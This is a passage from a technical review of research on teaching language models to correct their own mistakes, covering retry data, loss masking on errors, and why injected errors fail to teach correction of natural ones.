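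Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, worked. Fine-tuning on as many tokens of retry data as the model had seen in pretraining raised its accuracy on the same problems to 88.3%, compared with 91.6% for a model trained on retry data from the start. On the longest hard problems with the question last, the fine-tuned model reached 95.6%, compared with 91.7% for the model trained on retry data from the start. However, the fine-tuned models had seen twice as many tokens in total, and they did no better than models pretrained on retry data for twice as long.

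Ye and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to detect errors with a very small change to its weights but needs a large change to learn to correct them. They conjecture that a model has to revise its internal computation after a mistake to find another way forward. They recommend putting retry data into pretraining and strongly discourage waiting until fine-tuning to add it.

Full fine-tuning succeeded after pretraining entirely on data without errors, so a model does not have to see corrections from the beginning. The LoRA runs changed only the embeddings and the query and value matrices in the attention layers. Ye and colleagues describe LoRA at rank 256 as almost equivalent to full fine-tuning, yet the two gave very different results. The weights that LoRA did not change, including all the feed-forward layers, may explain part of that difference.

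In Tsui's fine-tuning experiment, by contrast, LoRA was enough to shrink the blind spot of Llama-3.1-8B considerably. The two results are compatible if fine-tuning can bring out a skill that a model already has but cannot easily teach it a new one. Llama was pretrained on broad text that includes some corrections, whereas the iGSM models were pretrained on data with no errors or [BACK] tokens.

### Fake errors from later steps

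Outside a synthetic dataset, usually no program can tell which steps would be wrong. Ye and colleagues therefore tested two easier ways to make retry data from correct solutions. The first takes a quantity from a later step of the same solution and inserts its name too early, followed by [BACK], which requires no understanding of the problem. The second picks any quantity from the problem text that the solution has not yet used, whether or not the solution needs it.

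Some of these errors are actually valid steps. In the library problem, the number of shelves is given as 5, so a model could correctly define it at any point. If the program inserts "Define Library's Shelf as [BACK]" after the first step, it marks a valid step as wrong.

The next table averages accuracy on the longest problems over the four rows of the previous one. Error-free training averaged 81%.

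| Source of the inserted name | Retry rate 10% | Retry rate 20% | Retry rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities that are not yet computable | 87% | 91% | 94% |
| Later steps of the solution | 90% | 89% | 53% |
| Unused quantities in the problem | 83% | 85% | 77% |

At low rates, names from later steps were about as useful as true errors. Ye and colleagues suggest that these names discourage the model from skipping steps. At a rate of 50%, where true errors gave the best results, names from later steps gave far lower accuracy than error-free training. This is probably because [BACK] then follows valid steps so often that it no longer reliably marks an error.

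This is also the study's best indication of how much the main result depends on clean labels. In the true retry data, [BACK] follows every wrong name and never a right one, and the solution always ends up on a valid step. Human writers and language models cannot guarantee this, because they miss some errors, "correct" some steps that were right and replace some wrong steps with other wrong ones. The fake errors introduce only one of these faults, valid steps marked as wrong, and at a high rate that alone reversed the benefit.

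Other features of iGSM make correction easier than it would be in ordinary text. Every error is of the same kind, [BACK] comes immediately after it, and the program can generate unlimited new examples. The models were also tiny compared with current ones. Ye and colleagues present the study as a controlled way to find principles for training larger models, and do not expect developers to use iGSM data directly.

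### Tests outside iGSM

*RetrySQL* (Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues, 2025) came closest to repeating the experiment on a practical task, translating questions into SQL database queries. It trained OpenCoder, a code model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 9,135 questions with known queries. GPT-4o wrote out the reasoning steps behind each query, and a program then inserted later steps too early, each followed by [BACK]. As in iGSM, some of the inserted steps were probably not real errors.

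The researchers continued OpenCoder's pretraining on this data, adjusting all its weights, and tested it on 1,534 questions. They ran each generated query on a database and compared the rows it returned with the rows returned by the correct query.

| Training data | All questions | Challenging questions |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| Retry rate 10% | 56.5% | 36.8% |
| Retry rate 20% | 58.7% | 40.3% |
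| Retry rate 30% | 58.7% | 43.3% |
| Retry rate 40% | 56.8% | 34.6% |
| Retry rate 50% | 57.6% | 37.8% |

Retry data improved overall accuracy at every rate, by up to 4 points. But it reduced accuracy on the challenging questions at three of the five rates, whereas in iGSM the gain was largest on the hardest problems. Raczkowska and colleagues point out that difficult questions in this dataset do not always need long reasoning. They also suggest that the overall gain may be smaller than in iGSM because their set of training examples was fixed. Their margins of error come from generating answers five times with each trained model, so they do not measure variation between training runs.

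They considered whether the extra steps might help only by making the training data more varied, without teaching correction. Against this, they showed that the model assigned lower probabilities to its chosen tokens just before [BACK] than just after it. But the errors in the training data were random, so a model that had only learned to imitate them would also be uncertain which wrong step to write and more confident about the right one that follows.

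LoRA failed here too, reaching at most 50.1% overall, compared with 54.7% for the model trained on error-free data. Raczkowska and colleagues take this as confirmation that retry data requires training all the weights. Their comparison does not establish that, because they trained all the weights of the error-free model. Without a LoRA model trained on error-free data, the low score could be due to LoRA itself rather than the corrections.

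*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) studied models pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers tested 40 OLMo-2 checkpoints, saved at different points in pretraining, on six datasets of mathematics, code, logic and factual questions. They gave each checkpoint a wrong chain of reasoning followed by "Wait,". At least one explicit correction appeared in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset when the errors were planted, and in 154 when they were the models' own. Accuracy after planted errors also tended to rise with more pretraining.

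Models can therefore learn some correction from ordinary text without added retry data, although these models needed a prompt to show it. The difference between 231 and 154 is hard to interpret because the tests on the models' own errors were harder, using only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly. Those tests also had far fewer examples, which made even one success less likely. For one set of grade-school problems, there were 68 to 140 examples, compared with 9,070 planted errors.

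In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), researchers enriched mathematical web text with useful reasoning behaviors, such as checking results and backtracking. They continued the pretraining of Llama-3.2-3B on this text and then applied RL. The model performed about as well as a Qwen model that had responded well to RL, while a control model improved little. This is closer to what Ye and colleagues recommend for real models, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of errors and corrections in pretraining, because the enriched text contained several behaviors and the comparison came after RL.

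## Whether training on mistakes teaches the mistakes

With the ordinary next-token loss, retry data trains a model to make mistakes as well as to correct them. Masking the loss on the errors prevents this, but the evidence on whether models need masking is mixed. Ye and colleagues found that masking made almost no difference when they pretrained models on iGSM problems, while two later studies got better results with it in fine-tuning.

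### What training does to a wrong token

Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible next token a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Let p(k) be the current probability of token k. If the training text continues with token y, one training step changes the score of k by an amount proportional to

1 − p(k) if k = y, and −p(k) otherwise.

In the pen problem, suppose the model gives 28 a probability of 0.7 after "36 − 8 =". A training example with 28 raises the score of 28 by 0.3 units, while an example with the error 24 lowers it by 0.7. These effects cancel when seven in ten examples contain 28, because 7 × 0.3 = 3 × 0.7. With enough training, the model's probabilities therefore approach the frequencies in its training text. If three in ten examples contain 24, the model learns to write 24 about three times in ten. Training on the correction that follows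 does not undo this, because the correction comes after a prefix that already contains 24.

The next table shows which parts of the example "36 − 8 = 24. That is wrong: 36 − 8 = 28" become more probable with each kind of mask.

| Text to predict | Prefix | No mask | Mask on the error | Mask on the error and the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 36 − 8 = | Yes | No | No |
| That is wrong | 36 − 8 = 24. | Yes | Yes | No |
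| 28 | 36 − 8 = 24. That is wrong: 36 − 8 = | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If only the error is masked, the example doesn't directly make either 24 or 28 more probable after the first "36 − 8 =", so the model has to learn what to write there from other examples. But learning to predict "That is wrong" still changes how the model represents the 24 internally, because the prediction relies on that representation.

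A loss mask is different from an attention mask, which controls which tokens the model can read. Ordinary language models have an attention mask that hides later tokens. If it also hid the 24, the model would have to predict "That is wrong" without seeing the mistake, and would learn to object to steps regardless of what they contained. For this reason, *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* masked the loss on wrong steps but left the attention mask unchanged. The aim was for the model to learn an internal representation of what errors look like.

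### How often a model writes the errors it has learned

A model can give an error some probability and still rarely write it. Ye and colleagues argue that a model can favor correct steps even when half of its training steps are wrong, provided the errors are random enough. The following calculation works through a case they mention, with two right options and eight wrong ones, using illustrative numbers.

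If half the training steps are wrong and the errors spread evenly over the eight wrong options, the model learns a probability of 0.25 for each right option and 0.0625 for each wrong one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, so it is always right. Sampling picks an option at random, and a temperature T controls how strongly it favors the probable ones:

p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ p(j)^(1/T)

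At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same and the model errs half the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling. The two right options then have a combined weight of 2 × 0.25² = 0.125, and the eight wrong ones have 8 × 0.0625² = 0.03125. The model therefore errs 0.03125 ÷ (0.125 + 0.03125) = 20% of the time.

Now suppose all the errors fall on one wrong option. Its probability is 0.5, twice that of either right option. Greedy decoding is then always wrong, and lowering the temperature increases the error rate.

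| Decoding | Errors spread over eight options | All errors on one option | Errors masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 20% | 67% | 0% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

With a mask, only the right options count towards the loss at the start of the step, so their probabilities approach 0.5 each. (The zeros in the last column are an ideal, since real models also make mistakes that nobody taught them.)

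A lower error rate helps even if the errors are concentrated on one wrong option. With two equally common right options and a single wrong one, greedy decoding is right as long as fewer than a third of the steps in the training data are wrong. But even in a dataset with errors in only 5% of its steps, one particularly hard kind of step could still be wrong most of the time, with the same mistake.

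In iGSM, a program draws the wrong names at random, which is close to the favorable case. Mistakes by people or language models are likely to be less evenly spread, because the same misunderstanding tends to produce the same wrong step. A model trained on retry data has also learned to correct errors, so a wrong choice may only add some extra tokens if the model recognizes the mistake.

### iGSM with and without a mask

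Ye and colleagues isolated the effect of masking by training models on the same kind of retry data with and without a mask. They masked only the wrong names, and the models still learned to write [BACK] after them. The table gives average accuracy over all their tests, including problems as short as those in training. Models pretrained on error-free data averaged 91.8%.

| Training on retry data | Without mask | With mask |
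|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, retry rate 5% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| Pretraining, retry rate 10% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Pretraining, retry rate 20% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Pretraining, retry rate 50% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, rank 4, retry rate 20% | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, rank 16, retry rate 20% | 89.6% | 92.0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, rank 64, retry rate 20% | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, rank 256, retry rate 20% | 91.8% | 92.7% |
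| Full fine-tuning, retry rate 20% | 96.9% | 96.9% |

In pretraining, masking changed the average by at most 0.2 points. The difference looks smaller because the average includes short problems, which nearly every model solves. On the longest problems at a retry rate of 50%, masking raised the average from 93.9% to 95.0%, improving results on three of the four problem sets and lowering them on the other. At a rate of 20%, its effect on a single set ranged from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 2.6. Results can vary enough between training runs that a one-point gain could easily be chance.

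The models also made far fewer retries than their training data contained. At a retry rate of 20%, a 12-step training solution contains three wrong names on average. Models trained without a mask retried fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even on long problems. At a rate of 50%, the same solution would contain 12 wrong names, and the models retried two to four times, or fewer with a mask. These retry counts cover correct solutions.

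Ye and colleagues tested the models with greedy decoding or a beam search over four partial solutions, both of which favor probable steps, so the low counts do not show that the models failed to learn the errors. The models may well have given the wrong names the same probabilities they had in the training text, as in the calculation above. If so, plain sampling at a temperature of 1, which is common in RL, could produce many more errors, but the accuracy tests did not cover it.

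Some of the remaining retries at the 50% rate may come from late steps, where few quantities are left to name too early, so the errors concentrate on those few names. In a training example from Ye and colleagues, the same wrong name appears before each of the last two steps.

Masking mattered much more when training could change the model only slightly. At LoRA rank 4, it avoided most of the 6.6-point drop from the error-free model's average. The benefit shrank as the rank increased and disappeared in full fine-tuning. A small change to the weights may be enough to make wrong names more probable but not enough to teach the model to recover from them. The finding that masking is unnecessary therefore applies to training that adjusts all the weights on a large amount of data.

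Masking the error also does not protect against false error signals. At a retry rate of 50%, the models trained on names from later steps averaged 74.6% without a mask and 73.1% with one. Masking the inserted names could not help because the models still learned to write [BACK] after valid steps.

### Masking in fine-tuning

The clearest evidence for masking comes from software agents, models that fix bugs by issuing commands and reading the results. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on about 18,000 transcripts of a much larger model's work. Even successful transcripts contain failed commands, such as a request to view a file up to line 381 when it has only 380 lines.

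A program searched the terminal output for error messages and masked the agent's response that caused each one, but both the response and the error message stayed in the context. The program was designed not to mask responses that led to errors from running tests or reproducing a bug, presumably because a failing test is often the result the agent is looking for.

Tao and colleagues ran a true ablation by also training without the mask. They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Masking raised the share of issues resolved from 40.2% to 42.2% for the smaller model and from 50.4% to 52.6% for the larger one. These models had trained on easier tasks before harder ones. Without that ordering, the gains were 2.4 and 3.0 points. Each gain amounts to only 10 to 15 issues, but the models trained with masking scored higher in all four comparisons.

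Masking may have helped here but not in iGSM pretraining for several reasons. The errors were a model's real mistakes and may have been more repetitive than randomly drawn names. The training was also much shorter and started from a finished model. Finally, the terminal reported the errors, so the agent did not have to recognize them unaided. This feedback makes the study weaker evidence about correction within a single generation, where the model gets no outside signal.

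Training on some uncorrected mistakes did no visible harm. When Tao and colleagues added 4,000 transcripts in which the agent found the right file but failed to fix the bug, the smaller model's score rose from 41.0% to 42.2%. The mask removed only responses that had triggered an error message, so many of the failed edits must have remained in the loss. The useful steps in these transcripts apparently outweighed the bad ones.

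The other ablation is closer to correction within a single output. Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models to write an answer, a critique of it and, if the critique found an error, a revised answer. In examples with a wrong first answer, they masked that answer and trained the model on the critique and revision. When they removed the mask for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy fell on every benchmark they tested. They show the size of the drop only in a chart.

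Even with masking, fine-tuning alone lowered the same model's average accuracy across eight benchmarks from about 34% to 27%. Accuracy rose to about 40% only after two stages of RL. The comparison therefore supports masking the wrong answers, but it provides no evidence that fine-tuning on corrections is better than not fine-tuning at all.

Other studies use a mask without testing whether it helps. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Pi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models attempt 3,000 math problems eight times each, cut the failed attempts in half and sampled five new continuations from each cut. They then trained each model only on the continuations that reached the right answer, with the first half of its own failed attempt as masked context.

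For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of their own correct solutions. On AIME 2025, a math competition, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.0% before training, 34.7% after training on correct solutions and 37.5% after training on recoveries. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 40.0%, 43.3% and 45.3%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the mask, because they did not train a version with the first half in the loss. The choice of problems may also have contributed to the difference, since a recovery example requires at least one failed attempt and so is more likely to come from a hard problem.

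With the mask in this design, the model gets no direct training on how to begin a solution. Chen, Pi and colleagues also tried a mixture of 4,000 complete correct solutions and 6,000 recoveries. It did better than 10,000 recoveries alone on four of five benchmarks, mostly by less than two points.

In *Agentic-R1*, Du, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) joined wrong attempts by one teacher model to correct solutions by another, using a linking sentence such as "Wait, the code is not correct". They masked the wrong attempts and any code that failed to run so that the model would not learn to produce them, but they did not report a comparison without the mask. Researchers who teach models to abandon unsafe text mask the unsafe part for the same reason.

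Masking can keep a model from learning the mistakes without making it better at correcting them. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes using LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on responses that begin off-topic, admit the mistake and then answer the question. The researchers masked the off-topic part, then tested the model while steering its internal activations to disrupt its answers. The more correction examples the model had trained on, the more often it made a second attempt, but its success rate did not rise. The researchers caution that they tried only one training recipe and did not train the model under steering.

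### Training on flawed solutions that nobody corrects

If training on mistakes teaches them, the effect should be easiest to see when no correction follows. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning a small model, Gemma-2-2B, on solutions to competition math problems. A larger model, Gemma-2-27B, wrote all the solutions. Some reached the right answer, and others were wrong from start to finish, with made-up formulas and false lemmas. They trained on mixtures of the two and tested the fine-tuned models on 500 problems with greedy decoding. The training used no masking or corrections, so the experiment measures tolerance to errors, not the effect of masking.

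| Training solutions | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written by people, correct | 17% |
| Written by the larger model, right answer | 23% |
| Written by the larger model, wrong answer | 19% |
| 25% wholly flawed | 18% |
| 50% wholly flawed | 14% |
| 75% wholly flawed | 12% |
| 100% wholly flawed | 8% |

Chandra and colleagues conclude that models tolerate up to 25% flawed solutions, because that mixture did about as well as the human-written ones. But the human-written baseline is easy to match. Those solutions differ more from the text that the small model would write itself, which appears to make them harder to learn from. The natural control is the larger model's correct-answer solutions, and replacing a quarter of those with flawed ones reduced accuracy from 23% to 18%. Some of that loss could come from having fewer good examples, but this cannot explain the last row, where training only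 on flawed solutions reduced accuracy below the 12% that the model achieved before any fine-tuning, without worked examples in its prompt.

The solutions with wrong answers did less damage than the wholly flawed ones because many of their steps were sound. On grade-school problems, they worked slightly better than solutions with right answers. Gemma-2-2B scored 40% when trained on solutions with wrong answers, 38% when trained on solutions with right answers, and 29% when trained on human-written solutions. But on Countdown, a puzzle that requires an exact sequence of operations to reach a target number, the same model scored only 16% with wrong answers and 36% with right ones.

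Chandra and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer, who found that models tolerate many isolated slips, such as a single miscalculation, but are very sensitive to errors that corrupt all the later steps. This may help explain why retry data is relatively safe. A correction right after the mistake keeps it isolated, so the rest of the solution remains a good example.

### Finding where an error begins and ends

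Masking mistakes requires deciding which tokens are wrong. In iGSM, a program inserted the errors, so their exact locations are known. Han and colleagues put tags around each answer, and Tao and colleagues relied on error messages, which reveal failed commands but miss bad edits that run without an error. Ordinary reasoning often contains no such markers.

A solution to the pen problem might correct its mistake a line late: "36 − 8 = 24. 24 ÷ 4 = 6. Wait, 36 − 8 is 28. 28 ÷ 4 = 7." If the mask covers only the first 24, the model still trains on "24 ÷ 4 = 6". The division is correct, but the line also teaches the model to keep calculating from a wrong number instead of correcting it, the habit correction data is supposed to break. Extending the mask to that whole line avoids this but also removes some valid arithmetic from training.

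An error can also begin before anything visibly wrong is written. If a solution leaves out the sale and says "36 ÷ 4 = 9", the arithmetic is correct, so a program that checks it would find nothing to mask.

The final answer is also a poor guide to whether the steps are sound. Chandra and colleagues inspected ten Gemma-2-27B solutions with right answers and found that four were fundamentally flawed. Of ten with wrong answers, six had only minor problems. Filtering a dataset by final answer can therefore leave in many errors that are neither masked nor corrected, while masking every wrong solution in full would discard many good steps.

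Chen, Pi and colleagues avoid the search by always cutting the solution halfway, but they acknowledge that the first half may not contain a mistake. If it doesn't, the example only teaches the model to finish a sound solution. Cutting at three quarters of the length instead raised the score on AIME 2024 (from 56.7% to 60.0%) but lowered scores on AIME 2025 (from 37.5% to 35.8%) and several other benchmarks.

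When the boundary is uncertain, a wide mask may seem like the cautious choice, but it can remove the recognition step. For a model that signals its errors before correcting them, the chance of recovering from one is a product:

P(recovery | error) = P(signal | error) × P(right step | error and signal)

If the mask covers "That is wrong", training improves only the model's ability to find the right step after it signals an error. Suppose a model signals 2% of its errors and then finds the right step 90% of the time, so it recovers from 1.8% of them. Finding the right step every time would raise this to only 2%, while signaling half of its errors, with the same 90% success rate, would raise it to 45%.

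An experiment in robotics suggests that even a narrow mask might weaken a model's ability to recognize mistakes. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) trained a model to choose a robot's actions, predict what would happen and estimate the value of the outcome. When the researchers masked only the loss on the actions in failed attempts, the robot succeeded more often, but the model became worse at telling failure from success, even though it was still trained on the value of the failed attempts. The gap between the values it gave to successes and failures shrank from 0.0672 to 0.0308.

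## Injected errors that did not teach models to correct their own

A self-driving model trained only on recordings of good human driving is prone to the compounding errors that Ross and colleagues analyzed, because the recordings rarely show how to return to the lane. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) tackled this problem in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*.

That work inspired *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, by Wu, Kapur, Sahai and Russell (2025). According to Wu and colleagues, Goff and colleagues solved the problem by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the model to steer back. Wu and colleagues tried the equivalent for language models by inserting errors into worked solutions and training models to flag and correct them.

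The analogy is looser than it seems because Goff and colleagues' results support practice on a model's own errors, whereas Wu and colleagues tested practice on injected ones. The successful driving models steered the car themselves in a simulator and learned to recover from positions their own steering had led to. They passed all 24 tests of whether the car settled into a good position in its lane, while a model trained only on recordings passed 5.

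### A multiplication with an injected error

To multiply 1234 by 5678, a model can multiply 1234 by each digit of 5678 and add the results. The table shows this kind of solution with one injected error.

| Part of the solution | Text | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 1234 × 8 = 9872, 1234 × 7 = 8638, 1234 × 6 = 7404, 1234 × 5 = 6170 | Yes |
| Wrong step | 9872 + 86380 = 106252 | No |
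| Recognition | Ah! I made a mistake | Yes |
| Correction | 9872 + 86380 = 96252 | Yes |
| Correct steps | 96252 + 740400 = 836652, 836652 + 6170000 = 7006652 | Yes |

The injected error is a wrong carry. In the leftmost column of the sum, 8 plus a carried 1 makes 9, but the program changed the 9 to a 10.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. For each model and task, they trained one version on only clean solutions and another on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four errors injected at random steps.

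The injected errors were based on mistakes that models made after training on clean solutions. In multiplication, half of the errors in addition steps were wrong carries, and the rest changed one or two digits or shifted the result by a small amount. Language models were also tried as a source of errors, but they often pointed out the mistake immediately or made implausible ones.

The Sudoku solutions filled only "naked singles", which are cells where just one number is still possible. Half of the injected errors were invalid moves, such as repeating a number in a row, and the other half were moves in cells where more than one number was still possible. Training with invalid moves alone did not teach the models to correct errors.

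### Accuracy, recognition and correction

Training on injected errors raised multiplication accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. It raised Sudoku accuracy by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama but not at all for Gemma. The baseline was training on clean solutions, after which Qwen solved 92% of the multiplication problems and Llama only 2%.

Wu and colleagues measured correction directly by cutting solutions off right after their first error and letting the trained model continue. Some errors came from the injector, and the others were natural errors made by the version of the same model trained on clean solutions. The researchers counted an error as recognized if the model's next step was "Ah! I made a mistake", and as corrected if the step after that was right.

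| Model and task | Measure | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognition | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Correction | 99% | 40% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognition | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognition | 94% | 8% |

Models can fail to recognize an error, or recognize it and still fail to correct it. In multiplication, Qwen recognized most natural errors but wrote the right step after only about half of those it recognized (40 ÷ 78 = 51%), compared with 99% for injected errors. In Sudoku, Qwen recognized few natural errors. Since a correction counts only after recognition, it corrected at most 8% of all natural errors in that task.

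The scoring is strict because it ignores corrections that come later in the solution. Models recognize injected errors at high rates, but the scoring doesn't measure how often they would object to a correct step.

Correction is unlikely to explain all of the accuracy gain in Sudoku. If Qwen corrects at most 8% of its errors, correction can add at most 8 points to its accuracy, but accuracy rose by about 10. Unless the model detects its own errors more often than those of the clean-trained version, it must also have made fewer errors. In multiplication, a small gain is expected because Qwen had only 8% of the problems left to fix, and correcting 40% of those would add about 3 points.

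### Why the result was surprising

Wu and colleagues had reason to expect better results, because their injector could reproduce nearly all natural errors in multiplication. They took 100 flawed solutions, cut each one off just before its first error, and had the injector generate 10,000 wrong versions of the next step. These included the model's exact error in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama. For 70% of Qwen's errors, the injector produced the exact error more than 15% of the time.

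Their explanation is a distribution mismatch that remains despite this coverage. Models learn to correct injected errors, but natural errors depend on the context in ways that the injector does not capture. (Kumar and colleagues had already reported a mismatch in their work on SCoRe.)

The difference is easier to see when the probability of an error has two parts. Let s be the text before an error and e the wrong step. In the training data, the pair occurs with a probability proportional to

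u(s) × q(e | s)

where u(s) is the chance that the program picks that point for an error and q(e | s) is the chance that it inserts e there. When a model writes its own solution, the probability is proportional to

v(s) × p(e | s)

where v(s) is how often the model reaches that point and p(e | s) is its chance of making the error there.

The coverage test compares q with p at points where a model went wrong, so it does not check whether the injector puts errors at the same points as the model. The injector picks steps at random, while a model errs mostly on steps that are hard for it. If a model solves 92% of seven-step problems, it gets about 99% of its steps right, so nearly all injected errors replace steps it would have gotten right.

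On those steps, a model can recognize the error because the written result differs from the one it would calculate, and can correct it by writing its own result. It can do neither for a natural error if its own calculation gives the same wrong number. This would explain how a model can do almost perfectly on injected errors and still fail on natural ones that look the same.

The coverage test also leaves out Sudoku, where Qwen's recognition rate fell the most. The injected Sudoku errors may have resembled the natural ones much less.

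### Why models repeat an error they have flagged

In multiplication, Qwen failed to correct 60% of natural errors. It repeated the original error in 25% of those cases, or 15% of all natural errors. It recognized but failed to correct 38% of natural errors, so at most two in five of those failures were repeats. These figures do not support Wu and colleagues' claim that models almost always repeat the wrong step when they recognize an error but don't correct it.

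Repeats are still common enough to need an explanation. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn one circuit (a part of the network that performs a particular task) for calculating a step and another for checking it, without learning to use the result of the check to change the calculation.

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence for such a separation. It studied four small models, including the Qwen model that Wu and colleagues trained, on sums of two single-digit numbers. The models checked a sum in their middle layers, before their higher layers had finished calculating the result. The check mostly tested whether two numbers in the text matched. When a solution gave the same wrong number twice, a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size usually accepted it, even though the model could calculate every sum correctly. Feeding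 information from a late layer back into an early one greatly improved the model's error detection.

This supports the idea of two circuits, but it explains missed errors better than repeated ones, because a model that has written "Ah! I made a mistake" has already recognized the error.

The repeats may have a simpler explanation in the training data. After the recognition phrase, the next step was always the original correct one, such as 9872 + 86380 = 96252. A model could learn to write that step by redoing the sum, without learning to avoid the number it had just rejected. If its calculation caused the error, redoing it will often give the same result.

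More random sampling helped little. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1, Qwen's recognition and correction rates in multiplication hardly changed. Gemma and Llama improved modestly, and the gap between injected and natural errors stayed above 40 points. The wrong answer was apparently more than slightly likelier than the alternatives, since otherwise more random sampling should sometimes have produced a different one.

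The rejected step may also influence the new one because it stays in the context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems together with wrong draft solutions and asked them to check the drafts before solving the problems. On a set of competition problems, one wrong draft reduced the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9% to 17.5%. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models' solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without one were. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy.

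These drafts were complete solutions, so a single wrong line could have a smaller effect. Models can also repeat a mistake that is no longer in the context. PaLM 2 often wrote the same mistaken steps again after Tyen and colleagues had deleted them. Models also repeat themselves when reviewing a finished answer. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science problems, five models answered without long reasoning and then reviewed their answers. Of the wrong answers that stayed wrong after review, 56.1% were unchanged.

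### Other explanations for the failure

The training may have been too short. Wu and colleagues report 10,000 updates, each on four solutions of at most 1,024 tokens. That is no more than 41 million tokens, about a thousandth of what Ye and colleagues used when they successfully pretrained models on retry data. The reported figures also imply only about 20,000 injected errors, although Wu and colleagues mention about 100,000.

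The models learned the training task, since Qwen recognized nearly all injected errors. Giving the recognition and correction steps up to twice the weight in the loss made little difference. Much longer training might still improve correction of natural errors, but the study did not include a longer run.

Small size alone cannot explain the failure, because Ye and colleagues succeeded with models about a tenth as large. But correcting an error in their task, iGSM, meant naming another quantity, while correcting one in multiplication means redoing a calculation that the model has just gotten wrong. A larger model might do better on the second attempt, but Wu and colleagues report correction rates only for models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters. Results on contextual drag are mixed on whether size helps. Cheng and colleagues found that size did not substantially reduce the effect, yet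 GPT-5 lost less than one point on the problems where GPT-OSS-20B lost 34.

Wu and colleagues first suspected that checking a multiplication step was about as hard as doing it, so they added Sudoku, where checking whether a move breaks a rule is much easier than finding the next move. Accuracy improved more in Sudoku for two of the three models. But Qwen recognized only 8% of the natural errors in Sudoku, compared with 78% in multiplication, so easier checking did not prevent the failure.

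Sudoku was an imperfect test of this explanation. Filling a cell that has more than one possible number breaks no rule, and the number may be right. To recognize such a move as an error, the model has to work out which numbers could go in the cell. That takes less work than searching the whole grid for a naked single, but more than checking for repeated numbers.

Another weakness is that the natural errors came from a different version of the model. Wu and colleagues call them on-policy errors, but the version trained on clean data made them, and the version trained on injected errors only had to continue from them. Both versions started from the same model and learned from mostly the same kind of solutions, so their errors are probably similar. If anything, the test may be too easy, because the version trained on injected errors would get some of these steps right by itself, which should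 help it recognize the other version's errors. When it makes its own errors, it has already failed at those steps.

The remaining possibility is that natural errors are hard to correct whatever the training data, because they occur on steps the model cannot do reliably. Wu and colleagues could have tested this by fine-tuning on errors made by the clean-trained model, each followed by the correct step. This should help much more than injected errors if the problem is the mismatch between injected and natural errors, but it should help little if the steps are too hard.

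They considered training on a model's own errors but did not pursue it, because it would require an accurate checker and they wanted an alternative to RL. For these two tasks, though, a program could already check every step. They suggest that their results help explain why RL is effective at teaching self-correction, but they report no RL run on either task. The injected errors were not enough, plausibly because they didn't match the model's own, but the experiment does not show that training on a model's own errors would have worked.

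### Training on a model's own errors

A small experiment on harder math problems suggests that training on the right errors may not be enough. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, took wrong solutions by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and had GPT-5.6-Sol mark an error in each. A frozen copy of the same Qwen3 model then wrote a correction using a worked solution and a hint. They kept only corrections that reached the right answer and made sense without the worked solution, and fine-tuned each model on them, masking the flawed text before each correction.

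The table compares the models before training and after 48 updates on corrections. The competition scores are averages over five sets of problems.

| Measure | 4B, before → after | 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on unseen corrections (lower is better) | 0.414 → 0.361 | 0.418 → 0.385 |
| Right answers when continuing from an error | 91.5% → 87.7% | 86.3% → 86.9% |
| Right answers on competition problems | 60.4% → 53.2% | 62.5% → 60.1% |

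The models got better at predicting what a correction looks like, but not reliably better at recovering from errors. If the source of the errors were the only obstacle, training on the models' own errors should have helped more. But both models already recovered from most of the errors, which left little room for improvement, and the tests used only 25 and 20 questions.

The corrections may also have been a poor match for the models. In a control experiment with the smaller model, Qiu and Agarwal kept the same errors but replaced the corrections with ones the model had written without seeing the worked solution. Accuracy on competition problems stayed at 59.5%, compared with 53.2% for the original corrections, but recovery from errors still did not rise above its starting level.

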